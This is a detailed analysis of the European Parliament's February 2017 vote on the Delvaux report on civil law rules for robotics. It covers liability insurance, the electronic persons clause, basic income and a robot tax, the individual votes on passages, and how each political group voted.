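# The European Parliament's vote of 16 February 2017 on Mady Delvaux's robotics resolution

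## What Parliament was asked to vote on

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to propose civil law rules on robots, which in practice meant rules on who pays when a robot hurts someone or breaks something. According to the minutes in the Official Journal of the European Union (2017), 396 members voted for it, 123 voted against and 85 abstained. Most of the text dealt with ordinary matters such as insurance, testing, data protection and the training of surgeons. One clause went further and invited the Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", themselves liable for the damage they cause.

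Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Socialist, wrote the report behind the resolution. A former schoolteacher, she had run several ministries at home, including transport and education, before entering the European Parliament in 2014 and joining its centre-left group, S&D. The Legal Affairs Committee made her its rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through to a vote.

In January 2015 the Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robots and artificial intelligence, with members from the industry, internal market and employment committees as well as its own. Six other committees later sent in opinions, and Parltrack, a website that follows files through Parliament, lists 926 amendments to the drafts. The Legal Affairs Committee adopted the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and tabled it for the full Parliament on 27 January. Members debated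 it on the evening of 15 February. They voted on it the next day, as the ninth item in a session that began at noon after a speech by the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau.

### The committee's text

The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the text that reached the plenary, has 35 recitals (lettered paragraphs giving reasons), 68 numbered paragraphs making requests, and a long annex. It mainly asked for a directive on civil liability for robots. A directive is an EU law that each member state then writes into its own law. Producers or owners of some kinds of robot would have to insure them, much as drivers insure cars, and a compensation fund would pay where no insurance existed. Advanced robots would go on an EU-wide register. The Commission would consider setting up a European agency for robotics and artificial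 intelligence. An annexed charter contained a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. Designers, for instance, should build in kill switches. The committee also wanted the Commission to track which jobs robots created and which they destroyed. It raised the possibility of a tax on robots' work and a general basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work.

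The committee defined a smart robot as having "at least a minor physical support", so a program running on a server would presumably fall outside the definition. The text is inconsistent, though, and elsewhere extends the same liability rules to "robots and artificial intelligence".

The committee's argument for new liability rules started from the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985. The committee read the directive as covering only damage from manufacturing defects and requiring the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. But a care robot that left the factory without a defect could learn, over months in one household, to move in a way nobody programmed, and knock its owner down. The committee concluded that where robots take autonomous decisions, the traditional rules would fail to identify anyone who must pay. The recitals are not quite consistent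 on this point, because in another one the committee accepted that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could already face strict liability (liability without fault), in which case the injured person would have someone to sue.

The committee described two liability models and left the choice to the Commission. Under strict liability, the victim would have to prove only the damage and the causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. Under what the committee called risk management, liability would fall on the person in a position to minimise the risk, whether or not that person had been negligent. The committee did take the position that, except in cases of property damage, victims should never get less compensation merely because a machine had caused the harm. It also held that responsibility should be divided among the humans responsible according to how much control each actually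 had, so a trainer's responsibility would increase with the length of the robot's training.

### The clause on electronic persons

Electronic persons come up in paragraph 59, which is a list. When the Commission assessed the impact of its future law, it was to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions", and the committee gave seven examples:

- (a) compulsory insurance for specific categories of robot;
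- (b) a compensation fund that would do more than cover uninsured damage;
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into such a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) either one fund for all smart autonomous robots or a fund for each category, with one-off or periodic contributions;
- (e) a registration number that would let anyone dealing with a robot look up its fund and the limits of its liability for property damage;
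- (f) electronic personality;
- (g) a way for consumers to claim collectively against manufacturers.

Item (f) proposed "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", under which "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It added that the Commission might also consider applying electronic personality wherever robots "make autonomous decisions or otherwise interact with third parties independently".

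A company is already a legal person that can hold money, owe debts and be sued, though nobody mistakes it for a human being. Legal status as an electronic person would likewise make the robot itself owe the victim compensation. But a robot has no money unless somebody provides it. Items (b) to (e) describe a fund, the people who pay into it and a public register that links the fund to a particular machine. The clause does not settle whether the manufacturer and the owner would also remain liable, and this omission was one of opponents' main objections.

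The committee committed itself to little on electronic persons. Paragraph 56 placed responsibility with a human, "at least at the present stage", and the code for engineers also treated humans, not robots, as the responsible agents. The annex is stronger evidence, because the committee asked for a directive "following the detailed recommendations" set out there. Those recommendations include compulsory insurance and a fund, but not electronic persons. Parliament's short summary of the committee text, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), does not mention them either. A Commission that followed the request exactly would have produced a directive on insurance and compensation, plus an impact assessment that considered electronic persons. The idea was still more than one item in a list, since a recital also raised the question of whether robots needed a new legal category of their own.

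### The debate of 15 February

In January, Delvaux had presented the report as a way to keep robots "in the service of humans", in the words of a European Parliament press release, *Robots* (2017). The verbatim record of the plenary debate, the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki (debata)* (2017), prints her speeches in the original French under a Polish title. She opened the debate by saying that robots are not human beings and nobody was proposing to equate the two, and that European robotics is a strong industry that the report was meant to support. Kalogeraki's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) gives her approach in English as "regulate, without excess, when necessary".

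On liability, she mentioned only strict liability and risk management, and said the essential thing was that victims be compensated. She did not mention electronic personality in her opening speech. She spent more time on employment. She said that studies disagreed and nobody could predict whether robots would destroy more jobs than they created, but that many citizens she met were worried and politicians should take them seriously. If work became scarce, people would still need enough income to live in dignity. She therefore wanted a rational debate, backed by studies, on a universal income and how to pay for it, and did not want that debate stopped before it began.

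Several members attacked the clause on electronic persons during the evening, and Delvaux addressed it in her closing speech, calling it "la question qui fâche" (the sore point). She said the report did not claim that robots must receive legal personality, but asked the Commission to examine the legal solutions under discussion and their implications. She was surprised that a parliament would refuse to debate ideas that already had books and schools of thought devoted to them. Her description of paragraph 59 was accurate, but it probably did little to reassure members who objected to the idea itself and did not want the Commission to spend time on it.

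Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, answered on behalf of his colleague Věra Jourová. He was warm about the report but promised very little. He pointed out that EU law already applied to robots through the rules on machinery, product safety and data protection, among others. The Commission was consulting on liability for autonomous systems and evaluating the Product Liability Directive, and it planned cross-border corridors for testing automated cars. He accepted that innovators and consumers needed legal certainty, but said that digital technology made it particularly hard to determine who was liable and to what extent. He said Parliament's proposals would need "broader consultation and an in-depth analysis" before the Commission drew any conclusions, including on whether new legislation was needed. He did not mention electronic persons in either of his two speeches.

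### What a vote in favour could do

Moedas could be noncommittal because the resolution would not bind the Commission. Parliament amends and adopts EU laws together with the Council, where the national governments sit, but as a rule only the Commission can propose them. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament formally request a proposal. Parliament's press release, which EU Reporter ran as *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence*, explained on the day of the vote that the Commission may decline but must give its reasons. Even if the Commission had agreed at once, Parliament and the Council would still have had to approve a draft directive before any robot owner was required to take out insurance.

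An ordinary resolution needs only a majority of those voting, but the treaty requires a majority of all members of Parliament to support such a request. With 751 seats, that meant 376 votes in favour. The robotics report therefore carries a note in the minutes that adoption required a qualified majority.

The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, but that was only 20 votes more than the treaty required. The 85 abstentions and the 147 seats from which no vote came had the same effect as votes against. If 21 supporters had abstained, the request would have failed despite a tally of 375 to 123.

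The threshold applied only to the resolution as a whole. Individual passages needed only more votes for than against, and one recital was kept by 309 votes to 301.

### How members vote on parts of a text

Those smaller votes matter because Parliament rarely votes on a report like this one only as a whole. Political groups can ask beforehand for it to be divided. In a separate vote, members vote on one paragraph by itself, so a majority can delete it even if no one has tabled an amendment. The liberal group, ALDE, for example, asked for separate votes on both of the main paragraphs about the European agency. A split vote divides a single paragraph into parts, sometimes as small as a word or two. In a roll-call vote, the minutes list how each member voted; for most other votes on the robotics report, they give only a plus or a minus.

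In paragraph 3, the committee had written that robot technology should focus on complementing human capabilities "and not on replacing them". ALDE asked for a split vote on those last five words, and S&D asked for a roll call on them. Members therefore voted first on the paragraph without the words and then on the words alone, which they kept by 550 to 78, with 5 abstentions. ALDE also got a separate vote on the phrase "at least at the present stage" in paragraph 56, and members kept it too. Had they deleted it, Parliament would have declared without qualification that responsibility must lie with a human.

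Parliament held 28 roll calls on the report, 27 of them on amendments and single passages. The summary on Parltrack gives the final result as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, but the Official Journal of the European Union lists those figures for a roll call on one word, "strictly", in the recital about who might be strictly liable for what a robot does.

Deletion amendments are easy to misread because members who want to keep the passage have to vote against them. Two identical amendments, one from a group of at least 38 members and the other from the Eurosceptic EFDD group, would have deleted paragraph 59(f), so members who wanted the Commission to go on considering electronic persons had to vote no.

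## What the plenary struck out and what it kept

Both deletion amendments failed, so the text on electronic persons stayed in the resolution. The voting list that the European Parliament (2017) annexed to its minutes also records votes on 32 passages of the committee's wording, some voted on as a whole and others in parts. Members removed text from three of them: a call for a debate on basic income, a recital about job losses and a robot tax, and an item about consumers suing together.

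The table gives the main results. Members voted on an amendment to delete paragraph 59(f), so the table shows votes against the amendment as votes to keep the clause.

| Passage | Subject | To keep | To remove | Abstained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 44, second half | Debate on new employment models and a possible general basic income | 286 | 328 | 8 | Struck out |
| Recital K | Job losses; examining a robot tax | 288 | 302 | 22 | Struck out |
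| Paragraph 59(g) | Collective claims by consumers | no count | no count | no count | Struck out |
| Paragraph 59(f) | Electronic persons | 313 | 285 | 20 | Kept |
| Recital L | Concentration of wealth | 309 | 301 | 9 | Kept |
| Recital AC, second half | Whether robots need a new legal category | 433 | 170 | 7 | Kept |
| Paragraph 2, second half | Whether an EU agency should run the robot register | 412 | 202 | 14 | Kept |

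### Basic income

In the first half of paragraph 44, the committee asked the Commission to analyse different scenarios for a society with many more robots, and what each would mean for the viability of national social security systems. In the second half, it called for "an inclusive debate" on new employment models and on whether tax and welfare systems could be sustained. The debate would start from the premise that people need sufficient income, and would include "the possible introduction of a general basic income".

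ALDE and the centre-right EPP asked for separate votes on the two halves. Members kept the first, which asked the Commission to find out whether robots would undermine the welfare state, by 582 to 34, with 4 abstentions. They rejected the second, which called for a debate on what to put in the welfare state's place, by 328 to 286, with 8 abstentions.

The rejected wording was weaker than that of an earlier draft. The draft recommended that basic income be "seriously considered" and invited every member state to consider the idea. The European Parliament's committee report, which was the text before the plenary, mentioned basic income only as one possible subject of a debate. Basic Income News, a site that follows the basic income movement, reported the correct count but attributed the draft's recommendation to the rejected text.

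### The robot tax

In Recital K, the committee warned that robots might take over a large part of human work "without fully replenishing the lost jobs". It said that if governments kept raising revenue in the same way, welfare systems and pension contributions would suffer, and inequality might grow. It suggested that a tax on the work robots do, or a fee for using and maintaining a robot, "should be examined" as a way to fund support and retraining for people whose jobs had been reduced or eliminated.

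ALDE and the EPP each asked for a separate vote on the recital, but nobody asked to split it, so a member who shared the worry about jobs but disliked the tax had to accept or reject both. Parliament rejected the recital by 302 votes to 288, with 22 abstentions. The count alone doesn't show how many of the 302 objected only to the tax.

Other votes suggest that a milder warning about jobs would have passed easily. Members voted 594 to 13 to keep the half of recital I which states that robotics may transform the labour market, and 511 to 95 to keep recital J, on the vulnerability of lower-skilled jobs. The comparison is imperfect, because recital J is much more optimistic than K. Recital J also states that automation might not automatically replace jobs, could bring production back to the EU and could free people from monotonous work.

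Insurance Journal (2017) reported that lawmakers had rejected a proposal to impose a robot tax on owners. The committee had only wanted a tax to be examined, and it mentioned the idea only in recital K, not in any of the 68 numbered requests. Even if eight opponents had switched sides and saved the recital, Parliament would not have asked the Commission for a tax.

The next roll call was on recital L, where the committee wrote that robotics might concentrate wealth and influence "in the hands of a minority" while the middle class shrank. This was close to what it had written about inequality in recital K, but members kept recital L by 309 to 301, with 9 abstentions. Compared with the vote on recital K, there were 21 more votes in favour and 13 fewer abstentions, while the number against barely changed. The tax, or the bleaker forecast about jobs, may therefore have lost recital K a few votes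 it needed.

### Collective claims by consumers

Under paragraph 59(g), the Commission would have considered "a suitable instrument for consumers who wish to collectively claim compensation" from the manufacturers of malfunctioning intelligent machines. If a fault in one model of robot mower ruined a few hundred euros' worth of garden in each of ten thousand households, hardly anyone would sue alone, but a collective claim would spread the cost of suing. Item (g) was the only one of the seven in paragraph 59 about how injured people could bring a claim. The others were about who would pay and where the money would come from.

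ALDE and the EPP asked for a separate vote on this item too. No group asked for a roll call, so the minutes record only a minus sign, without numbers or names.

This cut was easy to miss. Genethique (2017), a bioethics news site, reported that members had rejected only the reference to basic income, which overlooks both paragraph 59(g) and recital K. The cut probably had little practical effect, because the items in paragraph 59 were only examples. The Commission could still study collective claims, just as it could have studied electronic persons if the deletion amendments had passed. By deleting an item, Parliament mainly signalled to the Commission that it did not wish to recommend it.

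### Electronic persons

The vote on deleting paragraph 59(f) was fairly close, with 285 in favour, 313 against and 20 abstentions. Parliament would have deleted the clause if 15 members who voted against had switched sides. ALDE had also asked for a separate vote on the clause, but the list records none, presumably because the failure of the deletion amendments had already settled the question.

Later in the session, members voted on recital AC, where the committee raised the question in more general terms. They kept the first half, on how robots fit into existing legal categories, by 556 to 42, and the second half, on whether lawmakers should create a new category for them, by 433 to 170. So at least 115 of the 285 members who wanted to delete the clause on electronic persons did not vote against raising the question of a new category. They may have objected only to the committee's suggested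 answer, or some may have thought the recital no longer worth opposing after they lost the vote on the clause.

The committee's diagnosis had far more support than this remedy. Members voted 452 to 131, with 30 abstentions, to keep recital AB, where the committee wrote that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be considered simple tools in others' hands. They also voted 547 to 45, with 16 abstentions, to keep recital AF, on the failure of traditional liability rules when a robot makes autonomous decisions. But compulsory insurance and a compensation fund rest on the same diagnosis, so a member could accept it without wanting robots to become persons of any kind.

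After the vote, two members gave very different accounts of what Parliament had just endorsed, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica* (2017), the verbatim record under its Dutch title. Andrejs Mamikins, of S&D, described electronic personality as a possible part of an insurance scheme to help compensate victims when no human could be held fully responsible. Branislav Škripek, of the conservative ECR group, feared that transhumanism, the movement to transform human beings through technology, was becoming law. He said that human rights belong only to humans and that ascribing them to artificial intelligence went against the order of creation.

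Neither account matches paragraph 59(f) very well. The committee proposed liability for robots, not human rights. Mamikins implied that electronic personality would apply only where no human could be held responsible, but the clause set no such limit, and its wording could include cases with an obvious human to sue.

### The agency and the smaller contests

ALDE challenged the proposed European agency for robotics and artificial intelligence in six places and lost each time. In the only roll call of the six, members voted 412 to 202, with 14 abstentions, to keep the second half of paragraph 2, in which Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether the agency should manage the register of advanced robots. Among the passages that members kept by roll call, only recital L and the clause on electronic persons drew more opposition. The other five votes concerned the heading above the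 agency paragraphs, the two main paragraphs themselves, a sentence in the annex about the register, and paragraph 67, on the financial implications of setting up an agency.

ALDE requested all 18 split votes on the report, alone or with another group, and many were over small points. One was on the word "definitely" in a recital about robots' influence on the workplace. In another, members voted by 501 to 120, with 10 abstentions, to keep the committee's belief that replacing people with robots "could dehumanise caring practices". They also kept a call for hospitals to set up committees on robot ethics, by 456 to 143, with 30 abstentions.

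ALDE had members vote separately on each of the four ethical principles for robotics researchers. Members kept beneficence (robots should act in the best interests of humans) by 606 to 12, and the principle that robots should not harm a human by 550 to 58. They kept autonomy, meaning a person's ability to decide freely on what terms to interact with a robot, by 507 to 70, and justice, which covered the affordability of care robots, by 515 to 68.

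Without a roll call, members kept the opening recital about Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, on which ALDE and the far-right ENF group had requested a separate vote. They also kept, again without a roll call, the recitals on Asimov's laws of robotics and on the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

### Thirteen amendments, three adopted

Members and groups tabled only 13 amendments to the report for the plenary. Parliament adopted three, all without a roll call, and none removed anything the press or the opponents had been arguing about.

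Amendment 1, from ALDE, changed paragraph 20, on privacy. The committee had asked for "a review of rules and criteria" on cameras and sensors in robots. Parliament instead asked for clarification of those rules within the framework for implementing the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2016 data protection law. A review might have reopened the rules, whereas clarifying them would mainly mean explaining how they apply to, for example, a home robot with a camera.

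The other two amendments came from S&D, Delvaux's own group, and credited Parliament's Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) panel and its research staff. Amendment 2 evidently added a STOA study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems (machines that software controls through sensors and networks) to the sources cited at the start. Amendment 3 added a recital stating that STOA's research unit had helped draw up the charter on robotics in the annex.

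Nine amendments failed. Because four from the group of at least 38 members were identical to four from EFDD, it took only five votes to dispose of them:

- EFDD's amendment 9, to the paragraph defining a smart robot, failed by 495 to 102, with 29 abstentions.
- Amendments 5 and 10, to the heading "Human repair and enhancement", failed by 485 to 125, with 24 abstentions.
- Amendments 6 and 11, to the paragraph under that heading, failed by 476 to 119, with 33 abstentions.
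- Amendments 7 and 12, to paragraph 44, failed by 504 to 112, with 10 abstentions.
- Amendments 8 and 13, to delete electronic persons, failed by 313 to 285, with 20 abstentions.

Amendment 4 lapsed without a vote because its support fell below the required 38 members. Four members, Albert Deß, Peter Liese, Teresa Jiménez-Becerril Barrio and Luis de Grandes Pascual, had withdrawn their signatures from amendments 4 to 8, and only three others signed. The lapse probably did not affect the outcome, since the order of the two sets suggests that amendment 4 was the counterpart of EFDD's amendment 9, which members rejected by a wide margin.

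The voting list shows that all three cuts to Delvaux's text came through separate and split votes. On paragraph 44, members first rejected the tabled amendments by 504 to 112 and then, in the split vote, removed the sentence on basic income. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) wrongly attributed the damage to the many amendments lodged, though Delvaux did lose the passage.

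### Three different final tallies

Parliament adopted the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, as Agence Europe correctly reported. Two other sets of figures have circulated as the final result, but both are from votes on single passages.

Parltrack lists 451 to 138 as the result of the final vote because it reproduces the European Parliament's own online summary word for word. Those figures are from the vote on the word "strictly" in recital AD. Without that word, the committee's sentence would have stated only that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be liable for what a robot does, not that they could be liable without fault. That result appears two lines above the final one in the voting list, so somebody probably copied the wrong line. The error increases the margin over the treaty's threshold from 20 votes to 75.

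Genethique reported that Parliament had adopted the resolution by 313 to 285, with 20 abstentions. Those figures are from the vote on electronic persons, and Genethique mistakenly counted the 313 members who opposed deletion as supporters of the whole report. They can't be the result for the whole report, because with 313 votes in favour the request would have fallen 63 short of the majority the treaty requires.

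### The adopted text beside the committee's

Most of what Delvaux's committee wrote about liability passed without a separate vote. Nobody tabled an amendment to paragraphs 49 to 58, and the only separate vote on them was a split vote on a few words of paragraph 56. Nobody contested compulsory insurance, the compensation fund, the two liability models or the rule protecting victims' compensation. Paragraph 65, the formal request for a directive, also passed unchanged. The cuts did not affect the law Parliament was requesting, because none of the three deleted passages appeared in the annexed recommendations for it.

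Paragraph 43 of the adopted text still contains the request to monitor job trends. Paragraph 44 now ends after the request to study social security systems. The list in paragraph 59 now ends with item (f), on electronic persons.

The deletion of recital K, on the robot tax, also changed the lettering. The old recitals L to W each moved up one letter to become K to V. S&D's new recital on the charter became W, so the recitals from X onwards kept their letters and the total remained 35. Recital K in the adopted resolution is therefore the warning about concentrated wealth that members kept by eight votes.

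Other differences did not come from a vote and look like the work of Parliament's editors. They corrected some grammar, shortened "artificial intelligence" to "AI" in many places, and dropped the word "detailed" from the title of the annexed recommendations and from the paragraphs referring to them. The recommendations stayed the same. In paragraph 35, the editors added the official number of the new medical devices regulation, 2017/745. They must have done so after 16 February, because the EU did not adopt the regulation until April.

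## How the political groups voted, and why

The centre-right EPP and the centre-left S&D cast 323 of the 396 votes for the resolution. Most liberals and nearly all of the far right voted against it, most conservatives abstained, and the left split three ways. Delvaux still blamed the EPP, along with the liberals and conservatives, for the cuts to her text. The EPP could oppose parts of the text and still support the final resolution because the groups divided differently on different passages.

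Parliament's minutes list members by name under their groups but give no group totals. The figures below come from counting those names, and each column adds up to the official result. They show votes for and against the whole resolution, votes to keep or remove single passages, and abstentions in each case.

| Group | Whole resolution | Electronic persons | Basic income debate | Recital K (jobs, robot tax) | Recital L (wealth) |
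|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 165–4–11 | 103–65–13 | 8–174–0 | 7–174–1 | 10–170–4 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 158–1–0 | 140–24–0 | 165–3–0 | 163–0–0 | 167–0–0 |
| ECR (conservative) | 1–7–49 | 2–52–3 | 6–50–1 | 3–53–0 | 2–55–0 |
| ALDE (liberal) | 10–43–6 | 10–51–2 | 12–48–1 | 8–53–1 | 3–56–3 |
| GUE/NGL (left) | 7–23–11 | 38–3–2 | 35–5–4 | 38–3–0 | 41–0–0 |
| Greens/EFA | 35–6–4 | 2–43–0 | 43–0–2 | 44–0–0 | 45–0–0 |
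| EFDD (Eurosceptic) | 14–5–0 | 13–6–0 | 15–4–0 | 14–5–0 | 14–5–0 |
| ENF (far right) | 4–29–1 | 4–31–0 | 0–35–0 | 8–7–19 | 23–11–0 |
| Non-attached | 2–5–3 | 1–10–0 | 2–9–0 | 3–7–1 | 4–4–2 |
| Total | 396–123–85 | 313–285–20 | 286–328–8 | 288–302–22 | 309–301–9 |

### The margin of 20 votes

The request needed 376 votes, and the EPP and S&D together provided 323. The Greens added 35, and another 38 came from the non-attached members and the five remaining groups, including 14 from EFDD and 10 from ALDE. If the Greens had abstained, the resolution would have had 361 votes and failed.

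A vote for the resolution is poor evidence that a member liked the idea of electronic persons. Of the resolution's 396 supporters, 113 had voted earlier in the session to delete the clause on electronic persons: 48 from the EPP, 33 Greens, 20 from S&D, 8 from ALDE and 4 others. Of the 45 Greens who voted on the clause, 43 voted to delete it.

### Who kept electronic persons in the text

Parliament kept the clause with the votes of S&D, the left and most of the EPP. Large majorities of the Greens, liberals, conservatives and far right opposed it. This alignment did not occur on any other passage in the table.

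The EPP was divided. Therese Comodini Cachia, who followed the report for the group, voted to keep the clause, while the group's leader, Manfred Weber, voted to delete it. She gave her reasons in the EPP Group's *AI* (2017), a press release from the morning of the vote, saying that robots would never be human but that for the purposes of liability "the various legal possibilities need to be explored". This was close to Delvaux's defence of the clause.

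Her colleague Marijana Petir, who had gathered signatures for the deletion amendment, argued that robots are objects made by human hands and warned that giving them legal status would release their makers and owners from responsibility. Jiří Pospíšil made a more legal objection, saying that European law had recognised natural and legal persons for two thousand years and that he did not want to add another kind so lightly. Petir voted against the resolution, but Pospíšil voted for it, as did Pavel Svoboda, who had said in the debate that he would support the report as a whole but back amendments on electronic persons and basic income.

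In S&D, Evelyn Regner defended the clause by pointing out that companies already have legal personality, and asked one critic whether he had read the report. Sergio Cofferati said that ethics concerns people and that those who create machines should bear the ethical responsibility, but he still voted to keep the clause. Of the 24 S&D members who voted to delete it, 17 were Italian. None of them explained why in the debate, although Elena Gentile and Caterina Chinnici spoke about other parts of the report.

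Speaking for the Greens, Jan Philipp Albrecht objected that a natural or legal person must be responsible for every decision a robot makes, with no gaps in liability. After the vote, he repeated in the Greens/EFA's *Robots and artificial intelligence* that responsibility must lie with humans. José Bové, a French Green, objected more broadly that the law of persons had so far covered only humans and groups of humans. He wanted the clause removed, along with the report's references to human "enhancement", which he associated with transhumanism.

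Opponents on the far right shared some of these concerns. Gilles Lebreton, for ENF, would have accepted compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund, but he thought legal personality would exonerate manufacturers and users, which would please powerful lobbies. He also believed that humans have a spiritual existence no machine can match. Joëlle Mélin, from the same group, predicted that electronic persons would soon acquire rights superior to those of fallible humans, though the clause mentioned no such rights. The four ENF members from Austria's Freedom Party, however, voted to keep the clause and later for the resolution. One of them, Georg Mayer, had written the transport committee's opinion on the report, but he did not discuss electronic persons in his speech.

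EFDD had put its name to one of the two deletion amendments, but all 13 of its members from Italy's Five Star Movement who took part voted against that amendment. Neither of the movement's speakers in the debate explained why. No GUE/NGL speaker explained why the left supported the clause so heavily.

Twelve members later submitted corrections to their votes on the clause. One was Arne Gericke of ECR, who had called legal personality for robots a "bioethical no-go" and urged colleagues to support the deletion amendments. He then voted against deletion. Such corrections do not change the official result. If the twelve had voted as they said they intended, the clause would still have survived, by 311 votes to 286.

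### Delvaux's "coalition of the right"

After the vote, Delvaux tweeted her disappointment at a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate", as Agence Europe reported. In a statement carried by EU Reporter, she said ALDE, the EPP and ECR had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market". Sylvia-Yvonne Kaufmann, S&D's spokesperson on legal affairs, named the same three groups in the S&D Group's *Robots can facilitate our lives but we must recognise challenges*.

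The complaint fits the vote on basic income well. The three groups voted 272 to 26 to remove a sentence that mainly called for a debate. It was the only passage in the report on which the EPP requested a roll call, so the group evidently wanted its opposition on record.

Several of its members had explained that opposition the evening before. Michał Boni, who also opposed new taxes, said programmes to help workers through the transition would be better than a general basic income. Axel Voss said the subject was difficult for his group and did not need to be in the report. Pospíšil thought such social questions had nothing to do with civil law on robots. His argument has some merit, since Parliament was asking for a directive on liability, but the committee had chosen to cover employment as well, and members kept plenty of other text on it.

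The three groups could not have removed the sentence alone, because 286 members voted to keep it. The other 56 votes against it came from ENF (35), non-attached members (9), GUE/NGL (5), EFDD (4) and S&D itself (3). Either ENF's 35 votes or the other 21 would have been enough to give the three groups a majority. Mélin had said that a universal income would not be enough to absorb the poverty she expected robots to cause. The three S&D members were all Belgian Socialists. One of them, Marc Tarabella, submitted a written statement that called for employment to be a priority but did not mention basic income.

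The far right's votes mattered even more on the two recitals. The three groups cast 280 votes against recital K, which included the robot tax, and needed other members' votes to defeat its 288 supporters. Nineteen ENF members abstained, and 18 of them then voted to keep recital L, on the concentration of wealth. If those 18 had also supported recital K, it would have survived by 306 to 302. Recital L survived because 23 ENF members joined the left in supporting it. Without any ENF votes on either side, members would have struck it out by 290 to 286. ENF's speakers did not explain why their members voted differently on the two recitals, though the tax is an obvious possible reason.

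Delvaux's claim that the three groups would not consider harm to the job market goes too far. The first half of paragraph 44 asked the Commission to study the effects of robots on employment and social security, and only eight of the 34 votes against it came from these groups (seven from the EPP, one from ALDE and none from ECR). They were willing to have the Commission investigate the problem, but most of them refused a debate that named basic income as a possible answer.

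The EPP, ALDE and ECR also voted differently on the resolution as a whole. The EPP cast more votes for it than Delvaux's own group did, while ALDE mostly opposed it and ECR mostly abstained. The EPP also split from the other two on electronic persons, and Delvaux could not have kept that clause without the 103 EPP votes for it.

### Why ALDE voted against the whole text

ALDE's opposition is harder to explain than the EPP's support. Before the final vote, the liberals had won the removal of the basic income sentence, the robot tax and collective claims, but they still voted against the resolution by 43 to 10, with 6 abstentions.

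No ALDE member gave an oral explanation of vote. The group's official speaker in the debate, Jasenko Selimovic, spoke mostly about the benefits of robots in healthcare and said he supported the report, even if he found it "sometimes fearful", but he voted against it the next day. Jean-Marie Cavada, whom Parltrack lists as the member following the file for ALDE, did not speak in the debate and also voted against.

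Two liberals speaking for other committees gave the clearest reasons in the European Parliament's record of the debate. Kaja Kallas, for the industry committee, objected to strict liability and electronic personality. She argued that people could not become active, empowered users of robots if the law shifted all responsibility onto the machines or their manufacturers. She added that a robot tax would "simply kill innovation" and drive engineers elsewhere. Dita Charanzová, for the internal market committee, rejected electronic persons as science fiction and opposed a new EU agency. She also denied that robots would take everyone's jobs, and cited an estimate that robotics could add more than €1 trillion to the European economy by 2025.

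ALDE's votes match these speeches closely. Of the 62 ALDE members who voted on recital AF, 61 accepted that traditional liability rules would fail when a robot made autonomous decisions, and one abstained. But 57 voted to remove the word "strictly" from the recital on who might be liable, and only five voted to keep the statement that autonomous robots are less and less like simple tools. The group lost both of those votes, as well as its challenges to the agency and the vote on electronic persons. The most likely explanation for its final vote is that the text still contained too much of what Kallas and Charanzová had attacked. Charanzová voted against the resolution, and Kallas does not appear in the final roll call.

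### Why ECR abstained

Angel Dzhambazki, who followed the file for ECR, told the plenary that he was still wondering whether to recommend voting against the report, because he had both moral and practical doubts. He said it took a uniform approach and overlooked the technological gap between central and peripheral member states. He also said consumers would end up paying for robot insurance and the new agency, and he expected neither insurers nor industry to support the plan. He accepted that the subject needed discussion but considered a legislative proposal premature.

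Dzhambazki abstained, as did 48 of his colleagues. None of them gave an oral explanation, so his speech is the best available guide to the group's reasons. Abstaining is consistent with wanting more discussion but no law yet, although here it had the same effect as voting against.

Seven ECR members voted against the resolution. Branislav Škripek complained afterwards that it brought confusion instead of answers, and demanded a guarantee that a human decision would always stand behind robotisation. Notis Marias had called in the debate for the EU to start legislating and had warned about wealth concentrating in a few hands. He voted to keep electronic persons, the basic income debate and both recitals, but then voted against the resolution without saying why.

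### Why the left and some Greens broke away

In GUE/NGL, 7 members voted for the resolution, 23 voted against and 11 abstained. The group issued no common explanation of the split. Of the 23 opponents, 22 had voted to keep the clause on electronic persons, so they evidently did not oppose the resolution because of that clause. All 23 had voted to keep the basic income debate. They may have opposed the resolution because it lost the passages on basic income and jobs, but none of them said so in plenary.

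Jiří Maštálka, GUE/NGL's lead member on the report, spoke favourably of it in the debate, and the group publicised his remarks about work. He said the Commission expected its robotics programme to create 240,000 jobs, while studies suggested that automation could eliminate about 140,000 in the Czech Republic alone. But he voted against the resolution. Lidia Senra Rodríguez also voted against it. She argued in a written statement that artificial intelligence would serve the ruling classes unless society set limits on its use. She agreed that regulation was necessary, so she seems to have opposed this text because she found it too weak.

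João Pimenta Lopes objected that the report left out military robots and covered too little of the exploitation at work. He also opposed harmonised EU law and another EU agency, because he wanted each state to control its own development. He and the other two Portuguese Communists voted against the basic income debate and electronic persons, and abstained on the resolution. Merja Kyllönen of Finland, by contrast, wanted the EU to lead on regulation so that others would not dictate the standards, and she voted for the resolution.

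The Greens lost ten votes, including those of all six French members. Bové and three other French Greens voted against the resolution, and Karima Delli and Pascal Durand abstained. Delli regretted in the group's press release that the text did not go far enough on employment and social security. Among the other Greens, Reda (2017), in *Ensuring people's self-determination in the age of robotics and artificial intelligence*, had drawn attention before the vote to the call for a discussion of new employment models, and Heidi Hautala had told the plenary that Europe needed exactly this discussion. Both voted for the resolution even though Parliament had removed the call.

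Dario Tamburrano and his 12 Five Star Movement colleagues made the same choice, voting for the text that remained after the plenary's cuts. Tamburrano had called the report the most lucid and far-sighted text he had read, and had hoped that the plenary would not distort it. He had particularly praised its openness to examining a basic income.

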